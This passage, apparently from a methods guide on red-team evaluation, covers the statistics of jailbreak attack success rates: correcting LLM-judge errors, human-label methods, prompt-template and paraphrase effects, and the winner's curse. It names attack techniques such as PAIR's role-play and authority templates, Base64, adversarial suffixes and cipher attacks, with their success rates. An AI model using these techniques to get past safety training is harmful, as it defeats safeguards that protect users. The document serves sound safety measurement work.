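If a judge has the same TPR and FPR in every vulnerability category, correcting the success rates widens the gaps between categories but can't change their order. A team that only wants a ranking gains nothing from the correction unless the judge's error rates differ between the items the team ranks.

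Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which such a difference makes two equally vulnerable systems look different. Attacks on both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of harmful responses from A and flags 16% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for B. Most of the judge's errors on A are missed harmful responses, which lower the measured rate, while most of its errors on B are false alarms, which raise it.

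Correcting both systems with the averaged error rates makes the comparison worse. With a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, the corrected rates are 38% for A and 62% for B. The gap should be zero, but the correction widens it from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same thing with real data when it compared two small models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, which no correction formula can fix.

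Differences of this kind also occur in safety tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suspect that attacks that add nonsense strings produce more confused responses and therefore more false alarms. Schwinn and colleagues point out that one defense, Circuit Breakers, trains models to produce garbled text when a request is unsafe, which may be harder to judge than a plain refusal. If so, turning on the defense would change the judge's error rates as well as the true success rate.

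A tester therefore needs error rates for each category, target model and defense in the comparison. Borrowing them from a broader test can give impossible results. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied error rates from a full test set to easier subsets, and 30 of the 35 corrected scores exceeded 100%.

Estimating a judge's error rates separately for each combination of attack and target model takes many human labels. The test set in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) contains 11,100 human-reviewed responses, but with 12 attacks and 11 target models, that is only about 84 per combination. One attack, GCG, succeeded 6.7% of the time, which leaves about six successes per combination from which to estimate TPR. Pooling labels across models would provide more successes, but Fiedler suggests first calculating TPR − FPR for each model and checking whether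 the difference between models could be zero. He considers this a minimum requirement, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a small sample.

### False alarms over many attempts

The formulas so far apply to one attempt per goal. With ASR@K, each extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a model refuses everything, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is

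$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

If a judge independently mislabels each safe response as a successful attack 1% of the time, a perfectly safe model would have a one-shot ASR of 1% and an ASR@100 of 63%. An attack that makes 100 attempts would look far stronger than one that makes a single attempt, even though neither works.

The judge's FPR would have to be about 0.05% to keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 attempts. Showing that the FPR is that low would take about 7,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

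Real false alarms probably accumulate more slowly, because they tend to come from the same goals. If 10% of goals draw responses that the judge wrongly flags a tenth of the time, and the rest never do, the average FPR is still 1%, but the false ASR@100 is only 10%. A tester therefore can't predict the error in ASR@K from the FPR alone.

Having people read the flagged responses is more dependable, but reading one per goal may not be enough. If 20% of flagged responses are actually harmful, one flagged response is weak evidence that the attack worked on that goal. With ten independent flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is 89%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

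The same arithmetic complicates the precision correction. Multiplying ASR@K by a precision of 20% gives every counted goal a 20% chance of being a real success, which is far too low for a goal with ten flagged responses. If many of Best-of-N's goals had several flagged responses, this may partly explain its drop to last place.

### Combining judge labels with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the measured rate without estimating TPR or FPR. People label a random sample of the responses under test, and the judge labels both the sample and the rest. The estimate is

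$$\hat\pi=\bar y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(r_{\text{rest}}-r_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar y_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample that people call harmful, and the two *r* terms are the shares that the judge flags in the rest and in the sample. Suppose people find 8 harmful responses in a sample of 100. The judge flags 26 of the same 100, but only 20% of the other 10,000. The sample probably contains more harmful responses than usual, so 8% is probably a little high. With a λ of 0.24, the estimate becomes 6.6%.

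The value of λ determines how much the judge's labels count. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, uses the value that minimizes the estimate's variance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the variance of each method. For a judge with the HarmBench classifier's error rates and an unlimited supply of judge labels, their formulas imply that a margin of 5 points either way takes roughly this many human labels:

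| Method | True rate 45% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 380 | 70 |
| Original PPI | 140 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 130 | 60 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 200 | 300 |

At a true rate of 45%, PPI++ makes each human label worth almost three. At 5%, it saves only about a fifth of the labels, and the original PPI and Rogan-Gladen do worse than ignoring the judge. Most flagged responses are false alarms at that rate, so a flag carries little information. This is awkward for anyone testing defenses, because the better a defense works, the less this judge helps to measure it. (The figures for 5% are rough, since 60 labels would include only about three harmful responses.)

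Rogan-Gladen's labels can be reused in later tests as long as TPR and FPR stay the same, while PPI normally needs a new labeled sample for every rate. The table leaves out this advantage.

Estimating twenty rates, such as those for ten categories with and without a defense, would take 1,200 to 2,600 human labels if each rate needs 60 to 130. If each category has only 100 goals and each goal is attempted once with and once without the defense, there are 2,000 responses, and people could read them all. PPI is worth using when there are many more responses than people can read.

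Tests on real data have been less encouraging than the theory. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. With 41 to 49 human labels per pair of models, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. About 45 human votes alone would give an interval of about 25 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena data would make Rogan-Gladen more precise than human labels alone. Under their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on human labels alone when the true rate is 50%, and about 96% when the true rate is 5%.

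*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved a more general limit. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still. This limit may matter less for attack success, because a judge can recognize a refusal without being able to carry out the harmful request. At a true success rate of 45%, the HarmBench classifier would save more than half of the labels.

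*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest application to safety. It tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The method converts the limit into the rate the judge would report for a model exactly at that limit, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty about TPR and FPR. With the HarmBench classifier, a limit of 25% becomes a reported rate of 36%. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the margin lowers this to about 31%. The paper tests the method on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful chatbot responses, but not on jailbreaks. PPI was usually better at detecting safe models, but this method shows how the judge errs.

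A team can use a small pilot to estimate how many human labels it needs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula based on R², the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's labels explain. For the HarmBench classifier, R² is about 0.66 when the true attack success rate is 45% and 0.20 when it is 5%, so a pilot on a strong attack would badly underestimate the labels needed once a defense has lowered the rate. If the team instead keeps labeling until the confidence interval looks narrow enough, ordinary intervals are no longer valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that stay valid in that case.

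### Harms without an agreed answer

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about some harms. Annotators can usually agree on whether a response explains how to build a phishing website, but they may never agree on whether a joke is hateful. In such cases, one can fairly object that there is no true success rate to estimate. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes. Feng and colleagues leave human disagreement as an open problem and warn that their results hold only relative to the annotators' labels.

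The objection is right that the corrected number estimates how often a particular group of people, following a particular rule, would call a response a success. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy is meaningless without a written definition of success. A group with another definition might get a different rate, but the difference matters for choosing defenses only if it changes the category's rank.

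Another option is to keep annotators' disagreement in the data. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses the distribution of human labels as its target instead of a single correct answer. For an attack success rate, a response that three of five annotators call hateful could count as 0.6 of a success. PPI can estimate such an average without modification, while Rogan-Gladen needs a yes or no for each response. But an average of 60% could mean that annotators split three to two on every response, or that they unanimously call 60% of the responses hateful and the rest not hateful. A developer would probably want to handle these cases differently.

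## Prompt wording, templates and model settings

Correcting a judge's errors with human labels doesn't show how the target model would have answered a differently worded request. Rewording can change the compliance rate substantially. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), an open Qwen 3.5 model complied with about 16% of harmful requests translated into French, which was close to its rate for the plain requests, but with 31% of those that cited a supposed expert and 59% of those rewritten as logical appeals. A system prompt designed to improve refusals lowered the rate for logical appeals to 46%.

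A tester can change the prompt in several ways without changing the goal. The tester can use a template that puts the goal inside a role-play story or says that someone in authority has approved it. The tester can also add a system prompt telling the model to be cautious, paraphrase the goal, or change the chat format, which marks where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins. A test that fixes all of these and varies only the goals gives an attack success rate (ASR) for one combination of them.

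This causes trouble when a team ranks vulnerability categories. If a test puts its fraud goals in a role-play story and its weapons goals in plain requests, the difference between the two ASRs is partly due to the templates, and adding goals will not show how much. Using the same template for both categories removes only the template's average effect. A story might help an attacker get hate speech, which fiction can contain, but not working malware. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats refusals as depending on both what a request asks for and how it is phrased. When a template's effect varies by category, statisticians call it an interaction, and a tester can measure it only by trying each category with several templates.

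### System prompts and opening instructions

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested whether such changes shift ASR by more than chance. They sent the 520 requests in AdvBench to seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and switched parts of the prompt on and off. One part was a system prompt, which for most of the models asked for caution and harmlessness. Another was an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase. They also varied the attack. Base64 encodes the request as a string of letters and digits, and the suffix attack adds nonsense text found by an automated search. Six models have results with and without the system prompt:

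| Model | Base64, with system prompt | Base64, without | Suffix, with system prompt | Suffix, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.1% | 31.2% | 3% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 11.7% | 10.4% | 9% | 13% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT) | 96.2% | 92.9% | 85% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B (Anthropic) | 8.3% | 16.5% | 15% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B (CAI) | 84.8% | 84.0% | 17% | 24% |

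The labels in brackets distinguish versions of a model by their safety training. Removing the system prompt significantly changed the success rate of Base64 on four of the six models and of the suffix attack on five, but not always in the same direction. On the Anthropic-style version of Mistral, it doubled the success rate of Base64 and nearly halved that of the suffix attack. A team would therefore rank the suffix attack as the bigger threat if it tested with the system prompt, but Base64 if it tested without. With 520 requests, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. However, Machado and colleagues seem to have repeated the suffix search for each prompt configuration, so part of the change may come from a different suffix.

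The instruction to begin with an agreeable opening had a much larger effect. Without it, Base64's ASR fell below 1% on all seven models, and one version of Zephyr dropped from 96% to zero. Machado and colleagues describe their changes as small modifications, but asking for an agreeable opening is a known jailbreak technique, so removing it takes away part of the attack. Even so, a scorecard row labeled "Base64" could show 96% or 0% for the same model, depending on whether the prompt included that instruction.

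The significance test is less informative than the rates because it compares the judge's 1-to-5 ratings as if they came from separate sets of requests, although the requests were the same. Llama 2's ASR under one unchanged configuration is reported as 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2% in different comparisons, so a two-point shift may only reflect variation between runs.

### Three templates for one attack

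PAIR, the attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, comes with three templates. These go to the attacking model and tell it to use role-play, a logical appeal or an endorsement from an authority. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran all three on 100 HarmBench goals against two small open models, with up to three rounds of rewriting. After three rounds, the results were:

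| Template | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 55% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 69% | 75% |
| Mean of the three | 59% | 67% |
| At least one of the three | 88% | 93% |

The last row is the union, the share of goals on which at least one template succeeds. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates are complementary, or succeed on different goals. This may be true, but the union also gives the attacker three attempts instead of one. If the templates succeeded independently, the unions would be 93% and 96%, slightly above the observed figures. Three runs of a single template might give a similar union if luck played a large part in each run. Comparing one run of each template with three runs of the authority template would settle the question, but the study did not do this.

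Maple and colleagues also propose a measure of how far the best result is from typical:

$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

Most of the variant sensitivity reported for PAIR on Mistral comes from the length of the attack, not its wording. The measure is 0.425, which suggests that the headline success rate of 69% is far from typical, but the mean includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds, which are weaker by design. Comparing only the three templates after three rounds gives 0.14.

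### Paraphrases

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested paraphrases on a far larger scale. They removed the harmful words from each request to leave a sentence frame with blanks, translated the frame, and filled the blanks with up to five sets of words. (They call the frame a template, although it is part of the goal and not wording placed around it.) Each frame also had two paraphrases, which they filled in the same way. One test set came from 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages and the other from 500 WildGuard requests in 44 languages. The table gives the ASR of the paraphrases minus that of the main frame, in percentage points:

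| Model | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | −3.10 | +3.69 |
| Apertus 8B | −1.91 | +1.57 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.61 | +1.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.55 | +1.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.15 | +0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.01 | +0.09 |

Paraphrasing lowered ASR for six of the seven models on HarmBench and raised it for all seven on WildGuard. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because a paraphrase mostly restates a HarmBench request, which is one direct sentence, but can change the framing of a WildGuard request, which is often a long scenario. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The largest shift is under four points, and the shifts for Qwen and GPT-OSS are negligible.

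They also count how often the paraphrases beat the main frame for the same request in the same language. By this count, the paraphrases look more dangerous for four models on HarmBench, although the pooled rates do not show this. The pooled rates are the better guide because the count is biased toward the paraphrases. There are two paraphrases and only one main frame, so when successes are rare, the paraphrases' ten tries are more likely to include one than the main frame's five. GPT-OSS has an ASR of 0.4% with either wording, yet the paraphrases do better in 328 comparisons and worse in 202.

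The most vulnerable broad category also depends on the test set. It is misuse on HarmBench and crime on WildGuard. Neuwinger and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of harms in each set, but the requests differ in style too, and the results can't separate the two explanations.

Other evidence suggests that neutral rewording has little effect on average. In a smaller experiment, Neuwinger and colleagues compared requests that named the same local people or groups, either in the original frame or reworded around the name. For Apertus 8B, the ASR was 13.1% with the original frame and 13.9% with the rewording. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the corresponding ASRs were 13.3% and 14.4%.

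*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reaches a similar conclusion about averages but a different one about individual goals. It compares 370 plain English requests with a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question, using five older commercial and open models. Only 6 of the 20 comparisons with the plain request were significant after correction for multiple testing, though the tests could easily have missed moderate effects. Five of the six were decreases in ASR, and the other was an increase for GPT-4o mini, from 7.6% to 13.5% in Chinese. Some of the decreases were large, such as DeepSeek V3's drop from 18.9% to 6.8% when the request became an indirect question.

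Between 5% and 13% of the goals, depending on the model, failed with the plain request but succeeded with at least one other wording. The average success rate can therefore stay almost constant across wordings while the set of goals that succeed changes. Repetition doesn't explain this, because all the tests ran at a temperature of zero, and sending the plain request five times produced no new successes on any of the 370 goals for either of the two models checked.

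### Adding templates to the standard error

The earlier variance formula had one term for the choice of goals and one for chance in the responses. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a more general version. If *n* goals each get *m* attempts with every one of *T* templates, and *J* judges rule on all the responses, a shortened form is

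$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{goal}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{goal}\times\text{template}}}{nT}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nTm}$$

The template term measures how much the average ASR varies between templates. The goal-by-template term covers templates that work unusually well or badly on particular goals. (Messing's version has further terms, such as one for judges who are stricter about some items than others.) Adding goals shrinks every term that contains *n*, but it doesn't shrink the template and judge terms.

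For example, if the standard deviation between templates is 8 percentage points, a test with one template has a standard error of at least 8 points, however many goals the tester adds. Its 95% interval therefore extends at least about 16 points on either side of the estimate. With four templates, the minimum standard error falls to 8/√4, or 4 points.

Eight points is a realistic figure. The success rates of the three PAIR templates have a standard deviation of 8.7 points on Mistral and 7.4 on Qwen, though some of that spread is chance. Three values are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the values are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

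A tester can use more templates without collecting more responses. If the true attack success rate is 30% and each of 100 goals gets one attempt, the ordinary standard error is 4.6 percentage points. Including the variation between templates raises it to about 9 points if all 100 goals use one template, and to about 6 if the tester randomly assigns 25 goals to each of four templates.

A template that raises every category's ASR by 8 points doesn't change their ranking, so its average effect cancels when all the categories use it. Only the variation specific to each category can affect the order. If that variation has a standard deviation of 8 points, two categories tested with one shared template must differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 8, or 22 points, before the gap can be distinguished from the effect of wording. Four shared templates reduce this to 11 points.

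The same limit applies to judges that favor particular systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit for language models that score chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, two judges with 30 questions separated the systems as reliably as one judge with 77. For AI agents, the software around the model, called the harness, can have a similar effect. Messing reanalyzed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on command-line tasks, covering 17 models and six harnesses. The published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. After Messing included variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

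Across Messing's tests on safety ratings and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that account for variation across judges and prompt wording. In the safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

That last figure doesn't measure the effect of attack templates, because Messing used 141 fixed pairs of prompt and response, and the only wording that varied was in the judge's instructions. Those instructions can matter more elsewhere, as in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), where their wording moved one model's harmful rate between 13.3% and 37.5%. The large share for judges applies only if the result is meant to hold for other judges. A team that always uses the same judge, and only wants to compare that judge's ratings over time, can leave the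 judge term out.

### Which templates belong in the average

The template term depends on which templates the tester chooses to count. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, calls this choice substantive rather than technical. It adds that rerunning a single prompt supports conclusions only about that prompt.

In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance explained by wording to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the answer format. That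 seems right, but a tester who included it would have reported that wording has a very large effect.

In their other experiment, Maple and colleagues tested 36 variants of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a cipher and then sends the request in it. On Mistral 7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of goals, the mean across variants was 16%, and every goal succeeded with at least one variant. But according to the paper's description of the settings, the best variant leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it doesn't encode anything. The low mean probably reflects a small model's difficulty in reading the cipher more than any ability to resist the attack. Adding more unreadable variants would lower the mean further without making the model safer.

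A company that ships a product with one system prompt should run its tests with that prompt and leave variation between system prompts out of the standard error. It can't treat the attacker's template the same way, because the attacker chooses it.

### Mean, worst template and union

The three ways of combining templates can give different pictures of the same model. Neuwinger and colleagues put 200 requests into ten jailbreak templates from PyRIT and sent each version once, at a temperature of zero:

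| Model | Request alone | Mean of ten templates | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 8.0% | 26.1% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 19.6% | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.5% | 0.45% | 4.0% |

Olmo is the most vulnerable model when the request is sent alone, but Apertus and Llama are more vulnerable than Olmo when templates are used. Against Olmo, the average template works no better than the bare request, but an attacker who tried all ten would succeed on about half of the requests. Against Apertus, the share of requests on which at least one template succeeds is well below the 95% expected if the ten attempts were independent and all requests were equally hard, so most or all of the templates fail on some requests.

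The mean attack success rate over templates estimates typical exposure, so it suits a team that is dividing a budget among categories and expects many attackers with different habits. In an unweighted mean, an obscure template counts as much as one spreading on public forums, so the team should give more weight to the templates it expects to see.

The template with the highest attack success rate (ASR) is the right summary when attackers can copy a published jailbreak and use it for everything. It can inform whether to block that template or delay a release until the model resists it. However, the highest of several measured rates tends to be too high, because which template ranks first depends partly on chance. If ten templates all have a true ASR of 30%, and each is tested on its own 100 goals, the highest measured rate will average about 37%. Retesting the top-ranked template on new goals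 removes this bias.

Blocking the most successful template may also help less than its ASR suggests. If a filter completely blocked PAIR's authority template on Mistral, which succeeds on 69% of goals, an attacker could switch to the logical appeal template and still succeed on 55%.

The union suits decisions about persistent attackers, such as whether to limit attempts or add a filter that checks the model's output however the request is worded. In the test of five wordings, DeepSeek V3 has a higher mean than Gemini 2.5 Pro (15.7% vs. 10.2%) and a higher worst rate (20.0% vs. 14.9%), but a lower union (about 25% vs. 27.8%). This last difference is small enough to be chance, so a team worried about persistent attackers would have little reason to prefer Gemini, despite its lower mean.

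Like ASR@K, a union grows and accumulates false alarms as the number of tries increases, so two unions are comparable only if they cover the same number of templates and attempts. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing the ASR for each variant together with the mean and the union. Publishing the result for every goal under every template would be more useful, because readers could calculate the union for any subset of templates, including those that remain after a defense blocks the worst one.

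## Comparing many vulnerabilities at once

The highest measured attack success rate (ASR) on a scorecard with many vulnerability categories is usually too high, as it is in a test with many templates. Suppose a scanner covers 25 categories, each with a true ASR of 20%, and tests 50 goals in each with one attempt per goal. On average, the highest of the 25 measured rates will be about 32% and the lowest about 10%. One category will therefore appear to have about three times the ASR of another, even though all 25 are equally vulnerable.

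Significance tests don't prevent the mistake if the team runs enough of them. The 25 categories form 300 pairs, and at the 5% level about 15 of them will appear to differ by chance. These false differences cluster, because a category that happens to measure 32% will differ from many of those that measured low. Some scorecards will therefore have only a few false differences and others far more than 15, but more than nine in ten will have at least one.

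The top category's confidence interval is also misleading. For 16 successes in 50 goals, the 95% Wilson interval is 21% to 46%, which excludes the true rate. The interval is valid for a category the team picked in advance, but not for one picked because it had the highest success rate.

### The winner's curse

Every measured rate is a true rate plus some luck, and the category that comes out on top has usually had luck that pushed its rate up. Its rate will therefore tend to fall on a retest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, worked out its size for leaderboards of language models. When several models are equally good, the leader's score is too high by an average of δ/√*n*, where δ depends on the number of models and on how much their results vary. For 25 equal categories with a true rate of 20%, δ is about 1.97 × 0.4, so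 the overestimate is

$$\frac{1.97\times 0.4}{\sqrt{50}}\approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. (The exact binomial figure is 11.6.) Halving it takes four times as many goals. Models on a leaderboard answer the same questions, so some of their luck is shared and doesn't affect who wins. Vulnerability categories have separate goals and get the full effect. The curse is weaker when one category really is far worse than the rest, because it would come out on top without any luck.

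Xu and colleagues estimated that the leader's score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 public benchmarks. The two largest overestimates were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks, and the smallest was on one with 988. They also split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, each time picking the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. On a 50-task benchmark for following instructions, the leader's score dropped by an average of 7.8 points.

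A security team can mistake this drop for the effect of a defense. Suppose the team measures an ASR of 32% in the top category of the made-up scorecard, installs a filter that does nothing, and then tests 50 new goals. The ASR will be about 20%, and the filter will seem to have stopped more than a third of the successful attacks.

Reusing the original 50 goals may not help. If every goal has a 20% chance of success, the luck was in the responses, and the rate will still fall to about 20%. If instead a fifth of all goals always succeed and the rest never do, the luck was in which goals were chosen, and the rate will stay at 32%. The safest check is to run the retest with and without the filter and compare only those two runs. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* did this for four defenses, comparing each with an undefended run on the same 20 prompts. However,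 the defense with the lowest ASR of the four has probably had some luck too, so its rate is likely to rise on a retest.

### Fresh goals and shrinkage

A team can avoid the winner's curse by choosing the category on one set of goals and reporting its rate on new goals, which had no influence on the choice. If no new goals are available, the team can split the existing ones, but then it chooses on half the data and is more likely to choose the wrong category.

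Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, reduce this waste by splitting the data many times. In each split, they use one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the weighted result. They then average the scores over all the splits. They designed this method for people who try many prompts and deploy the best. It estimates how well the whole selection procedure works, so a team that needs the rate for one category is better off writing new goals.

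Shrinkage corrects the rates without new data by pulling each one toward the average of all the categories, with the noisiest moving furthest:

$$\tilde\pi_c=\bar\pi+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}_c^2}\,(\hat\pi_c-\bar\pi)$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average rate, SE is the standard error for category *c*, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates. The tester estimates τ² by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the variance of the measured rates. In the 25-category example, sampling error accounts for nearly all of the variance, so τ is close to zero and every category's estimate is near 20%. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 8 points, the fraction would be about two thirds, and a measured 38% would become 32%.

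Shrinkage can reverse the order of categories that have different numbers of goals, but it leaves the order nearly unchanged when the numbers are equal. Suppose attacks succeed on 5 of 10 goals in one category and 35 of 100 in another, and the average rate and τ are as before. Shrinkage lowers the small category's estimated rate from 50% to 29%, and the large one's from 35% to 32%. A team that sorts by raw rates would prioritize the small category based on only ten goals.

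Shrinkage is right on average but not for every category. It assumes that the categories resemble one another, so it will understate how much an exceptional category differs from the rest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested shrinkage on systems that repeatedly try changes and keep those that score well. Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but with 16 test items, the bias in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

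Xu and colleagues use a different correction. They repeatedly resample a smaller set of tasks, rank the models on it, and measure how far the top model's score on that set exceeds its score on the full set. They scale this excess to account for the smaller sample, then subtract it from the leader's full-set score. In their split-half tests, this reduced the leader's average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. But on the instruction-following benchmark, the correction removed only 4.6 of the 7.8 points.

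### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Neither remedy tells a team which differences are real. For that, it can run significance tests with a stricter limit on the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no true difference. Suppose a team tests whether a filter lowers ASR in each of six categories. The table lists the six p-values from smallest to largest, with the limit that each must meet under three common procedures:

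| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | All three |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | None |
| 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

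Without correction, five of the six results would count as significant. Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which leaves one significant result. Holm's procedure, which *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) sets out as a formula, compares the *i*-th smallest of *t* p-values with 0.05/(*t* − *i* + 1), starting with the smallest, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. This leaves three. Benjamini-Hochberg uses the limit 0.05 × *i*/*t*, finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. This leaves four.

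Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm among all the tests. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so it is usually the better choice. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as the expected share of discoveries that are false. A team that uses it at 5% and declares 20 differences should expect about one of them to be false. The original proof assumes independent tests, but comparisons between pairs of categories aren't strictly independent.

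In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of the 16 results were significant before correction and six after Holm's procedure. Reassuringly, the only result that lost significance was a negative control, a test included because the researchers expected no effect.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample size by 2.11. Distinguishing attack success rates of 30% and 20% would then take about 610 goals in each category instead of 290. Comparing all 300 pairs of 25 categories raises the multiplier to 2.7, and the whole test would need nearly 20,000 goals.

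A team that compares each category with a fixed limit needs only 25 tests instead of 300. It has to choose these comparisons before it sees the p-values, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* also requires. Otherwise, it could drop the comparisons that turned out badly and correct only for the rest.

### Tests that nobody reports

A tester who tries four attacks with three judges and five templates has 60 ways to compare two models. With 60 independent tests at the 5% level, about three will be significant even if the models are equally safe. If the tester publishes only the most striking result, readers won't know that it needs correcting for multiple comparisons. In practice the 60 results would be correlated, since all three judges can rule on the same responses. The expected number of false positives is still three, but they are more likely to occur together.

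Repeatedly checking results to decide when to stop also adds hidden tests. Someone who checks the p-value at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Methods that stay valid under continuous checking, like those for human labeling, avoid this problem.

Hidden choices affect the ASR as well as the p-value. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between which configuration looked best and how well the chosen one will do on new cases. In their experiments with a multiple-choice exam, the winning configuration's score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change the conclusion about which configuration to deploy.

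*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* is unusually open about how its success rule was chosen. Its main judge sorted responses into four groups, including "harmful" and "partial", and after seeing the judge's results, the researchers decided to count both as successes. The average ASR is 29.1% under this rule and 2.6% if only "harmful" counts. Readers can allow for the choice because the paper discloses it, but a written plan that fixed the attack, judge, template, success rule and number of goals in advance would have prevented the problem.

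### Seven models and 21 pairs

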